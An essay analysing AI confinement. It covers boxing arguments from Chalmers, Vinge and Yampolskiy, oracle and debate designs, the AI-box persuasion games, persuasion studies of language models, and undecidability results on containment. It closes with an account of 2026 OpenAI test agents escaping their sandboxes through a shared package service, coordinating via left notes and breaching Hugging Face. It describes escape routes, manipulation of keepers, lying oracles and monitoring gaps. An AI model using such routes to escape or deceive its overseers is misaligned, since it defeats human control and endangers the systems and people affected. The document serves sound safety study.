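A virtual world is therefore leakproof only if nobody ever looks at it. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless".

These premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that some information gets out. That is compatible with confinement as Yampolskiy defines it, since the confinement authority can authorise the observation. Chalmers also drew a stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will, and this needs further premises:

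4. People control the exit. The makers of the virtual world will presumably keep some way of giving the AI more access, since many of its benefits may depend on that.
5. There are things an AI could say or do that would lead people to open the exit.
6. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out what those things are.
7. It could gain that understanding by communicating with people or by reading what they have written.

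The fifth premise is the least secure. It is surely true of some people at some times, but a particular keeper on a particular day might refuse no matter what the AI said. For evidence, Chalmers pointed in a footnote to role plays in which a person played the AI.

### Does observing an AI let it influence the observer?

A star affects the astronomer who observes it but does not steer her. To steer an observer, an AI has to control something she sees, have some idea of how she will react, and need something done that she can do.

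Suppose a researcher runs a thousand virtual worlds and sees only the number in which the AIs cooperated with one another. Each AI can affect her only through that count, and changing it from 612 to 613 is unlikely to persuade her of anything. Chalmers similarly suggested, in his 2012 reply to critics, that superintelligent beings could run millions of simulated universes just to gather statistics at the end, with little danger to themselves, and that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes.

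Leakage is therefore a matter of degree, and keepers can reduce it by looking less closely. But the researcher can't tell from a count of cooperative worlds why the AIs cooperated, or whether they would do so outside. To find out, she would have to read what they wrote or watch what they did, which would give the AIs much more influence over what she saw.

Keepers can also deny the AI any feedback. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of a talk Chalmers gave that year, people must be able to see into the simulation, but the AIs inside must not be able to discern their reactions. Without seeing reactions, an AI cannot tell which of its attempts are working and has to rely on what it already knows. Chalmers did not think this would stop a superintelligence, which might try to escape just in case someone had designed its world. He hoped for an initial period of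 safe observation with AI at or somewhat above human level.

### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a thought experiment. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

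At that speed, the prisoner has about 12 days to think for every second that passes outside, almost two years for every minute and 114 years for every hour. "Years" of his time might therefore pass before the masters finished reading his first message.

Thinking faster gives the prisoner more time to prepare, but it doesn't get him more replies. If the masters take a minute to answer each message, a two-hour exchange contains at most 120 replies. He can spend nearly two years on each message, but he learns about his masters only as fast as they write. Extra thinking time helps enormously in chess, where the player knows all the rules, but it probably helps less in persuading a stranger, where part of the difficulty is not knowing enough about that person.

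Vinge doubted that speed alone was enough for the most profound kind of superintelligence. He called a mind that is only fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand dog years, would produce any human insight. His prisoner is dangerous because he is a person and already understands people. Speed would make a skilled persuader better prepared, but it might not help much if an AI doesn't understand human motives.

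The keepers may also control how fast the AI runs. Chalmers noted that people could slow down a simulation while they worked on other things, and keepers could go further and pause the AI whenever they were reading. The AI would then get no extra time to think during a month they spent checking an answer, whereas Vinge's prisoner would get more than 80,000 years. Pausing sacrifices some of the speed that made the AI valuable, although the keepers might not mind for a hard scientific question.

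The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment could escape without persuading anyone to unlock the door if his masters followed advice that had a consequence they did not foresee. They could protect themselves by following only advice they fully understood, but they would lose any advice beyond their understanding, which may be the main reason to consult him.

### Oracles and short answers

An oracle AI must be able to give answers, so proposals for one aim to limit the effects of those answers. The fullest treatment is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Armstrong summarises many of its methods in the companion paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

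Armstrong argues that a safe oracle should be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts for itself. Communists and libertarians would give such an AI different values, and each group would consider the other's AI unsafe. But they could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

An AI that can only answer questions relies on people to carry out its suggestions. This takes time and may be impossible in fields such as high-frequency trading, where programs make decisions in fractions of a second. The owner of a good oracle would therefore be tempted to let it act directly. Accuracy is also not a completely safe goal, because an oracle built to answer as many questions correctly as possible would have a reason to steer people towards easy ones, even if it had no interest in leaving the box.

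Armstrong suggests narrowing the channel further by allowing only three answers: yes, no and undetermined. He expects that an oracle would then need considerably longer to manipulate anyone. A wider format, such as a probability to three digits, increases the risk of a hidden message, though people may need fewer follow-up questions. The table shows roughly how much information different formats can carry, counting eight bits per character of text.

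| Format of the answer | Most it can carry | What people can learn | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Which of two known options is better | Any option they have not thought of |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 bits | The same, with a way to mark a bad question | The reason a question is undetermined |
| A probability to three digits | About 10 bits | How likely an event is | An explanation they could check |
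| A sentence of 100 characters | 800 bits | A new idea, such as the name of a substance to test | Most of the reasoning behind it |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | An argument or a simple design | Much less, but the page could also manipulate them |

*The AGI Containment Problem* warns that restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers would make it much less useful. It also advises against any two-way conversation with an AI past some level of intelligence. Even short answers leave the AI some influence, because a series of yes-or-no answers that look truthful can push research in a direction the AI prefers. If the people asking the questions also act on the answers, a single bit may be enough to do harm.

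*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about oracle design, considers an extremely narrow channel. The AI would look for a proof of a given statement from the standard (Zermelo-Fraenkel) axioms of mathematics, a simple program would check the proof, and people would learn only whether it passed. A false "yes" would require a fault in the checker, so people would not have to trust the AI. However, they would have to find important problems that they could turn into mathematical statements, and they would not get to read the proof. The dialogue also considers the opposite extreme, an oracle that writes the code for an AI that acts in the world. Such an oracle would be as useful as the acting AI but no easier to build safely.

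Another design, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to remove the AI's reason to manipulate people without shortening its answers. Before anyone reads an answer, a random event determines whether the keepers will seal it. If the answer is sealed, a program later compares it with what happened and rewards the AI for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. An AI that cares only about its reward then has no reason to write for human readers.

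This design works only for questions that a program can score without human help, such as next month's rainfall. The answers also describe a world in which nobody has read them. That can be useful, because if the oracle predicts that an unrepaired dam will fail, engineers can repair it. But the design depends on the AI caring only about the reward, which its keepers may be unable to verify.

### Checking one answer against another

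Keepers can also test whether the answers are honest. Armstrong proposes asking the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random sample of the answers. The keepers must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, or it might work out which questions they will check and answer only those honestly.

If a thousand randomly chosen answers all turn out to be correct, the keepers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the answers are wrong. That would be an excellent record for a human adviser, but it still allows up to about 300 wrong answers in 100,000, and an oracle that wanted to do harm would need only one, on the right question. Random checks are therefore poor at finding an oracle that lies very rarely, although they are good at finding an unreliable one.

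Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would go undetected only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if their motivations are different and unknown to one another. This requires building and running several different systems. Copies of one model would be cheaper, but they might well settle on the same lie because they had the same training.

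Comparing two oracles' answers also works badly when the answers are short. If the question is which chemical compound to use, there are millions of wrong answers, so two lying oracles will rarely agree by chance. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. Limiting each answer to one bit makes it harder for an oracle to manipulate its keepers, but it also removes most of what they could learn from the comparison.

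*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), lets the AIs see and attack each other's answers. Two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Debate is a method for training AI, not confining it, but it uses one AI to protect people from another's errors.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who sees a single answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and which computer scientists believe is much larger. Roughly speaking, each debater has a reason to point to the step where the other went wrong, so the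 judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument.

The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge can recognise the right answer to the last small question. A real judge may prefer the more persuasive debater to the more truthful one. Debate also lets through far more text than a yes-or-no answer, which makes it more useful than the narrowest oracles but exposes the judge to more influence.

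### Yampolskiy's safe questions

The protocol in Yampolskiy's 2012 paper limits what people may ask as well as how the AI may answer. He describes levels of communication from unrestricted conversation to none, and recommends an intermediate level at which people ask only "safe questions", which a person could answer without help from a superintelligence. The answer must also come from a restricted set, because open-ended questions would give the AI room for social engineering.

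His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she thinks they are equally likely to work. She asks the AI which to try first. A group of experts checks beforehand that the question is safe, and all contact with the AI goes through simple programs that cannot release it.

Yampolskiy argues that the answer can speed up progress but cannot change the outcome. Suppose exactly one of the cures works. A scientist who chooses by tossing a coin finds it after either three or six years, or four and a half on average. An honest AI reduces this to three years. A hostile one increases it to six, which is no longer than she might have taken by tossing the coin.

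This reasoning is sound for a single question but becomes weaker as the questions add up. After ten such choices, the AI has picked one of 1,024 possible paths. If one of those paths is disastrous in a way that the experts have missed, a hostile AI can reliably lead people to it, whereas coin flips would do so only about once in 1,024 attempts. To catch this, the experts would have to consider where the answers might lead in combination, which is much harder than reviewing each question separately.

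The protocol also gives up most of what people would want from a superintelligence. The scientist cannot ask for a third cure, or why neither of hers works. Few important questions seem to have exactly two answers that are equally likely, harmless and within human reach. Keepers might therefore relax the rules a little at a time as the AI proved helpful, until the channel was no longer narrow. The AI could not persuade machinery run by simple programs to release it, but it might find faults in those programs, and people would still read its answers.

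Yampolskiy wanted to keep the AI confined permanently, even if people had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought it was probably inevitable that someone would build an unconfined AI more capable than people, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. In his view, the narrow channel helps people decide whether to widen it.

### The AI-box role plays

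The role plays in Chalmers's footnote began in 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had met people who were certain that nothing an AI said could make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text conversation while the other person played the gatekeeper.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account by a later player, summarises the rules. The conversation lasts two hours, and the gatekeeper has to take part throughout. The AI player may not offer bribes or make threats outside the game. The gatekeeper loses by knowingly typing an agreed phrase that releases the AI, so being tricked into typing it doesn't count. If two hours pass without the phrase, the gatekeeper wins.

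Yudkowsky promised to pay his first two gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they did not let him out, but both did. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a personal website about the games, people then offered him up to $5,000 if he could convince them too. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped.

Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* reports that both men persuaded their gatekeepers on "many - but not all" occasions. It adds that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit.

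Five games are too few to estimate how often people give in. Three wins in five would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. People who volunteered to face Yudkowsky may have been unusually stubborn, since some had come to prove that they could resist. They may also have been unusually interested in arguments about superintelligence, and so more willing than most people to take the AI's side seriously. Nobody knows which effect was larger. Corwin avoided this problem by choosing his subjects, but his choice could also have affected the results.

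The players also kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. If a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that applies only in a game, such as wanting people to take AI risk seriously, his decision is weak evidence of how someone in a real laboratory would act. Players have published logs of some other games, but gatekeepers who won seem more willing to publish, so those logs probably overrepresent games that gatekeepers won.

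A real gatekeeper might be harder to persuade than the players in these games, since giving in could endanger everybody, while a player who typed the phrase lost only a few dollars or some pride. But a real AI might also be more persuasive than the human who played it. The games show that a person who has firmly resolved to say no can still give in, but they can't be used to estimate how often a trained gatekeeper would.

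### Measuring persuasion

Controlled experiments with language models give better numbers, but they measure how far a model changes people's opinions or answers, not whether it can get someone to break a security rule.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would move towards their opponent's side were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it, though the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people.

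*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, was much larger, covering 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personal information about the participant and the size of the model mattered less. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

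Unlike a gatekeeper, participants in political studies lose nothing by changing their minds. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to a gatekeeper's position. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a particular answer. The human persuaders could also earn money by succeeding. Participants chose the persuader's answer about 68% of the time with Claude and 60% with a human. When that answer was wrong, the figures were about 46% and 35%.

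These models could therefore match or beat ordinary people at changing minds, and mislead people who had a financial reason to be careful. The experiments do not show anything like the irresistible persuasion that Chalmers and Vinge expected from a superintelligence, since more than half of the participants whom Claude tried to mislead did not choose the wrong answer. However, all these models are now old. The quiz participants also usually had no way to know the right answer, whereas a gatekeeper has a simple rule to follow.

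A modest effect could still defeat a badly designed system. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of persuading any one keeper to break the rules. If it talks to a hundred keepers, any of whom can release it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Requiring several keepers to agree helps a great deal. If each of seven keepers has a 10% chance of giving in, and releasing the AI takes five of them, the chance of release is only about 1 in 5,700. Both figures are correct only if the keepers decide independently. An argument that persuades one keeper may persuade the rest, especially if they discuss it, so requiring agreement gives less protection than the second figure implies.

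### What the AI already knows

Chalmers's safest proposal was to keep the AI from knowing that people exist. According to *the leakproof singularity*, one of the rules in his 2009 talk was "no external input". In 2010 he argued that people should not communicate with the AI or give it information about themselves, and should even remove quirks from its virtual world that might suggest someone had designed it. An AI that didn't know people existed would have no reason to address them and wouldn't know how to persuade them.

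He did not think ignorance could be complete. People would design the AI's world, so a superintelligence might learn something about them by studying it. Armstrong also expects limits on input to be less useful than limits on output, because a superintelligence could infer far more from a question than the people asking it realised. The scientist's question about two cures, for example, reveals that someone outside has a disease, a laboratory and too little time to test everything. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that people could not measure such a leak, or even know they had made one.

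Language models, by contrast, are trained on text that includes psychology, fiction, arguments and discussions of AI confinement before anyone confines them. Chalmers warned that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology and then act so that the people watching it would let it out, even without direct communication.

Much of the strength of his proposal came from the AI's ignorance, which training on human text removes. A virtual world can still prevent a language model from acting directly on other computers, and the people running it can withhold facts about themselves, which the debates with GPT-4 suggest may sometimes be worthwhile. But they can't keep the model from knowing that people exist, what people are like, or that companies test their models.

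The loss also weakens the test Chalmers had in mind. Good behaviour by an AI that has no idea anyone is watching is strong evidence about its values. But a language model is trained on text that describes such tests, so it may behave well because it suspects it is in one.

A developer could try to restore the original conditions by training an AI only on a simulated world, with no human text. Such a system might be much safer to observe, but it would not know any human language, so people could not ask it about a disease or a broken program. Teaching it enough to be useful would mean giving it the information that Chalmers wanted to keep out.

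## Whether confinement can be guaranteed

Chalmers's case against confinement depends on how keepers behave, so better training or stricter rules might weaken it. A mathematical proof would be harder to answer. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2016) presents one. The theorem is correct but concerns a harder task than confinement.

### From the halting problem to harm

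The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and use the predictor to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. It would then do the opposite, running for ever if the predictor's output is yes and stopping if it is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, either output is wrong, so no such predictor can exist. Turing's proof rules out only a method that works for all programs, and many individual programs are still easy to predict.

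Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, in their sense, is to stop it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and to let it act otherwise. A keeper would therefore need a program, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm anyone. They prove by contradiction that it cannot exist:

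1. Suppose that Harm exists and works for every program and input.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Running T on I in isolation harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, carries out a procedure that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful procedure.
5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

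To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program a computer can run, may receive any input, and has at least one operation that harms people. Containing it would then require a program that cannot exist, so they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

### What the theorem leaves open

An ordinary laptop meets these assumptions about as well as a superintelligence does. It can run any program that fits in its memory, and if someone connects it to an industrial robot arm, it can also harm people. No program can decide, for all the software the laptop might run, whether the arm will ever hit somebody, but factories deal with this by putting a fence around the arm.

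The fence works without predicting anything. Confinement tries to do the same for an AI by leaving it no harmful operation to perform, so that the theorem's assumption that it has one is false. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run programs that an AI has written. If a program contains no forbidden instruction, the gatekeeper can approve it at once, even if nobody can tell whether it will ever stop. An AI that answers questions is harder to confine, because its harmful operation might be a sentence, and its useful sentences leave by the same route. The theorem is therefore a more serious problem for judging an AI's answers than for blocking its other channels.

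The theorem also concerns a perfect judge, one that stops everything harmful and allows everything else. A keeper can do without one by refusing to run anything she cannot show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, but say that even the best will make some errors in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Those errors could all be false alarms. The Linux operating system already takes this approach when users ask to add small programs to its kernel through a feature called eBPF. A verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

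Pérez-Acle proves that if a gatekeeper's rules never approve an unsafe program, they also fail to approve infinitely many safe ones, however long the rules are. One of these safe programs searches for a proof, under the same rules, that it is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The rules can't approve this program, because it would then find the proof and perform the operation. Its search therefore never ends, and it never performs the forbidden operation.

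A more ordinary example is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the safe will stay closed forever, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test. A gatekeeper who watched it for long enough would catch any violation, but could never prove by watching that the safe will stay closed.

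A time limit removes this difficulty. If every program must stop within an hour, the gatekeeper can run a copy in a sandbox for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that takes roughly the whole hour avoids this problem, since the program has no time left to do the opposite. The gatekeeper might as well skip the prediction, run the program in the sandbox and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

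### Leaks are harder to rule out than forbidden acts

Another of Pérez-Acle's rules is closer to Yampolskiy's definition of confinement, which is about exchanges of information. Under this rule, a program that reads one of two secret memos must publish the same report whichever memo it read. The rule is related to noninterference. No procedure can recognize every program that obeys it, and none can recognize every program that breaks it. Suppose the program publishes a line after reading the first memo but has so far published nothing after reading the second. It may never publish anything, in which case the missing line reveals which memo it read, or it may be about to publish the same line.

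Pérez-Acle also measured how often such problems arise in 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, and those usually did so early. Among the longest programs, a test that ran for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while one that ran for 32 steps missed only 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

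For the rule about memos, however, longer tests stopped helping. They still wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs that two of the longest tests had rejected and found that each published the same endless report for both memos, but at different speeds. His rule ignores timing, so he counts these rejections as errors. An observer who timed the reports could tell which memo the program had read, so a keeper worried about timing channels would be right to reject these programs.

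He concludes that the hard cases rarely arise unless somebody designs a program to defeat the gatekeeper. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a misaligned AI that writes its own programs, because it might design them for that purpose.

### Real AI systems and arbitrary programs

Yampolskiy expects confinement to fail in the end, but he does not base this view on the theorem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also reports the reply of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others that people can choose what to build, so nobody has to control an arbitrary machine that might as well have come from outer space.

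Alfonseca and colleagues can partly answer this. Their superintelligence can run any program, so the question is undecidable even for that one machine if the judge must be right about every input the machine could receive. But a keeper never faces every input at once, and undecidability does not prevent her from settling a particular case.

Yampolskiy accepts Russell's point in theory but doubts that it will matter in practice. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference might draw more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, which suggests that about 1% of researchers focus on safety. He estimates that even if these researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, leaving a 91% chance that people would have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

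Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of who will build what kind of AI. Even a careless company chooses the hardware, the length of each run and the network connections, so its AI is not arbitrary in the mathematical sense. Yampolskiy's claim is better supported if he means that most developers will not design their systems to be easy to verify, since developers of language models generally have not.

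*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2025) recommends building AI systems that are certain to stop. A typical neural network already meets this condition, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each output. If its input also has a fixed size, someone could in principle test every possible input. In practice there are far too many, since a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible values.

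Melo and colleagues suggest a filter as a more practical method. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the AI is certain to stop running, this guarantees that none of its output leaves without the judge's approval. They say the main difficulty is writing a judge that can recognise harmful output.

Agents also complicate the guarantee. Developers limit how much text a language model can produce in one reply, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and this process may never stop unless developers limit it too. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state it cannot leave. They add that this would let a program check, in principle, whether the agent is aligned, but would not make it aligned.

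The halting problem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but this is of little use in practice. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, and Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about such machines would need on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some programs. With only 300 bits, that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

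### Yampolskiy's other grounds

Yampolskiy has separate reasons for thinking that people cannot confine a powerful AI. He cites Chalmers's judgement that a leakproof world is impossible or pointless, and says researchers generally agree that nobody can maintain confinement. He also proposes a "Fundamental Thesis of Security" that every security system eventually fails.

Experience supports this thesis, but the thesis gives no time frame. It is therefore a weaker objection to temporary confinement than to Yampolskiy's own earlier recommendation to keep a superintelligence confined forever.

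He also argues that a less intelligent agent cannot control a more intelligent one indefinitely. He says that whatever controlled a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and would then need its own controller. This is a reasonable worry if control means understanding the AI's plans and overruling the bad ones. It applies less well to confinement, because a wall can hold a prisoner who is far cleverer than its builders. Intelligence would still help the prisoner find a weak point or persuade a guard.

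His proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable has a similar limitation. He argues that a person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But people can often predict a result without predicting the decisions that lead to it. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, but she knows that each bishop will stay on squares of the same colour.

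### What counts as a contained machine

The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues is about harm, so it does not directly settle whether a program could recognise a machine that keeps secrets. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Matthew Fox argues that this question is still open. His "contained machine" must not leak classified information through its answers or the way it computes them.

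The condition on how the machine computes matters because of Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result. The theorem implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program outputs for each input and some programs have it while others don't. Fox points out that containment, as he defines it, does not depend only on outputs. Two machines can give identical answers even though one writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so that machine is not contained, although the other may be.

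Rice's theorem therefore does not apply, and Fox concludes that nobody has shown containment to be undecidable. He proves that a property of this mixed kind is undecidable if only finitely many machines have it because of how they compute, but he does not show that containment meets this condition. His framework requires a prior decision about which information is classified, and it assumes that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot.

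Fox still expects containment to turn out undecidable, and cites the AI-box role plays as a reason. These are poor evidence for a mathematical claim because they concern whether people give in to persuasion. A better reason may come from modifying HaltHarm to print a classified sentence instead of running its harmful procedure. The modified program leaks if T stops. If it can also run T without exposing anything classified, it is contained whenever T runs forever, so a program that could recognise contained machines would solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle's result about the two memos uses essentially this construction. Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, but a direct proof probably would.

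### What engineers can prove

None of these results prevents engineers from proving that a particular barrier works. The developers of the seL4 kernel could prove their theorem about information flow because they were dealing with one program, which they could write with the proof in mind, rather than with arbitrary programs. They also did not have to predict what the software running on the kernel would do, because the theorem limits what any such software can do. If the theorem's assumptions held, it would apply even to a superintelligence.

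A capable AI might exploit flaws in the hardware, which the proof assumes to be correct, or timing channels, which the proof leaves out. Yampolskiy quotes several warnings about such gaps. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once told readers to beware of bugs in some code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that "provably safe" AI is feasible, partly because a proof concerns a mathematical computer, and applying it to a real one depends on people's current understanding of physics.

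The gap between the proof and the machine would be especially wide for a large AI model, which runs on many graphics processors. Babcock and colleagues were already worried about these processors in 2017. A verified kernel on each computer would remove one large source of bugs, but its proof would not cover the security of the processors or the network between them.

Formal proofs have also taken a lot of work to write, but AI could change this by writing them. Proof-carrying code, which Pérez-Acle lists among existing safeguards, requires each program to come with a proof that it is safe. A simple checker confirms the proof before the program runs. The gatekeeper does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so a confined AI could supply it along with the code. Melo and colleagues support a broader proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build powerful AI from components with proven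 safety properties.

Even if proofs took less work, people would still have to decide what to prove. An engineer can state precisely that no data may leave a computer except through one port, and a checker can confirm that a program follows this rule. But nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmless answer.

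## What happened when isolated AI agents got out in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In an August technical report, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The agents got out through flaws in an ordinary piece of software they needed for their work, not because of the limits that the undecidability theorems describe.

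### A sandbox with one useful connection

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, now on the market, and the other was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to develop a working attack on a flawed program. To see what the models could do at their best, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, so it relied more on the sandbox to prevent harm.

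OpenAI meant the sandbox to prevent uncontrolled network traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and activity that staff could not trace to a particular model. Each agent worked in its own container, without direct access to the internet. But many jobs in this research environment required packages, as the coding agent's repair of the online shop did. OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied packages to all the agents so that they would not contact public package servers. This also made installation more reliable.

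Agents in separate sandboxes turned this shared service into a place to exchange messages, and then into a way out to the internet. OpenAI's report shows how long this took and how many warnings came first:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent that needs files from the internet tries to get out through the package service and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the service asking others for a missing file |
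| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; at about this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the service breaks down, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of it, rebuilds it and adds restrictions |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
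| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 secrets stored in the company's internal systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool.

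OpenAI had six weeks between the first successful escape and the one that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Staff had seen parts of the problem, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. It began to suspect its own agents only after an alert about its internal systems two days later.

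OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for, so the estimate probably overstates how well the new monitoring would catch something unfamiliar. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

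### How the failure looks under Lampson's rules

Lampson's transitivity rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The package service could connect to the internet, so it was not confined, and OpenAI was trusting it much as Lampson's customer has to trust the supervisor. The agents could take control of the service even though its owner was honest. A service that a capable AI can call has to withstand attack by that AI, which is much harder to achieve than honesty.

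The agents also broke Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Notes left on the service outlasted the runs that produced them, so later agents could start from what earlier ones had learned. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which should have ended this, but agents set up a new meeting place on 8 July. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old meeting place was in use. OpenAI thinks that training rewarded improvised communication and made the agents more likely to think of setting one up. If so, part of the memory was in the model's weights, and cleaning a server could not remove it.

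The same problem returned on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the service. *The AGI Containment Problem* had recommended a secure reset after every test to prevent this kind of problem.

The agents sent each other messages through a storage channel, the kind that Lampson had thought fairly simple to close once designers had found it. They reached the internet through something closer to a legitimate channel, a service that OpenAI had provided to handle requests for packages and that the agents used for other requests. They did not need a covert channel such as the load on the system, and limits on a channel's capacity hardly mattered.

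OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the new meeting place between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

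These numbers are relevant to Schroeder de Witt's concern about confined agents coordinating. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a common meeting place that no one had arranged and developed their own rules for dividing up work. But they had a wide channel and could write in ordinary words, so the incident does not show that copies of a model could understand each other through a channel of one or two bits.

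### Cheating or going rogue

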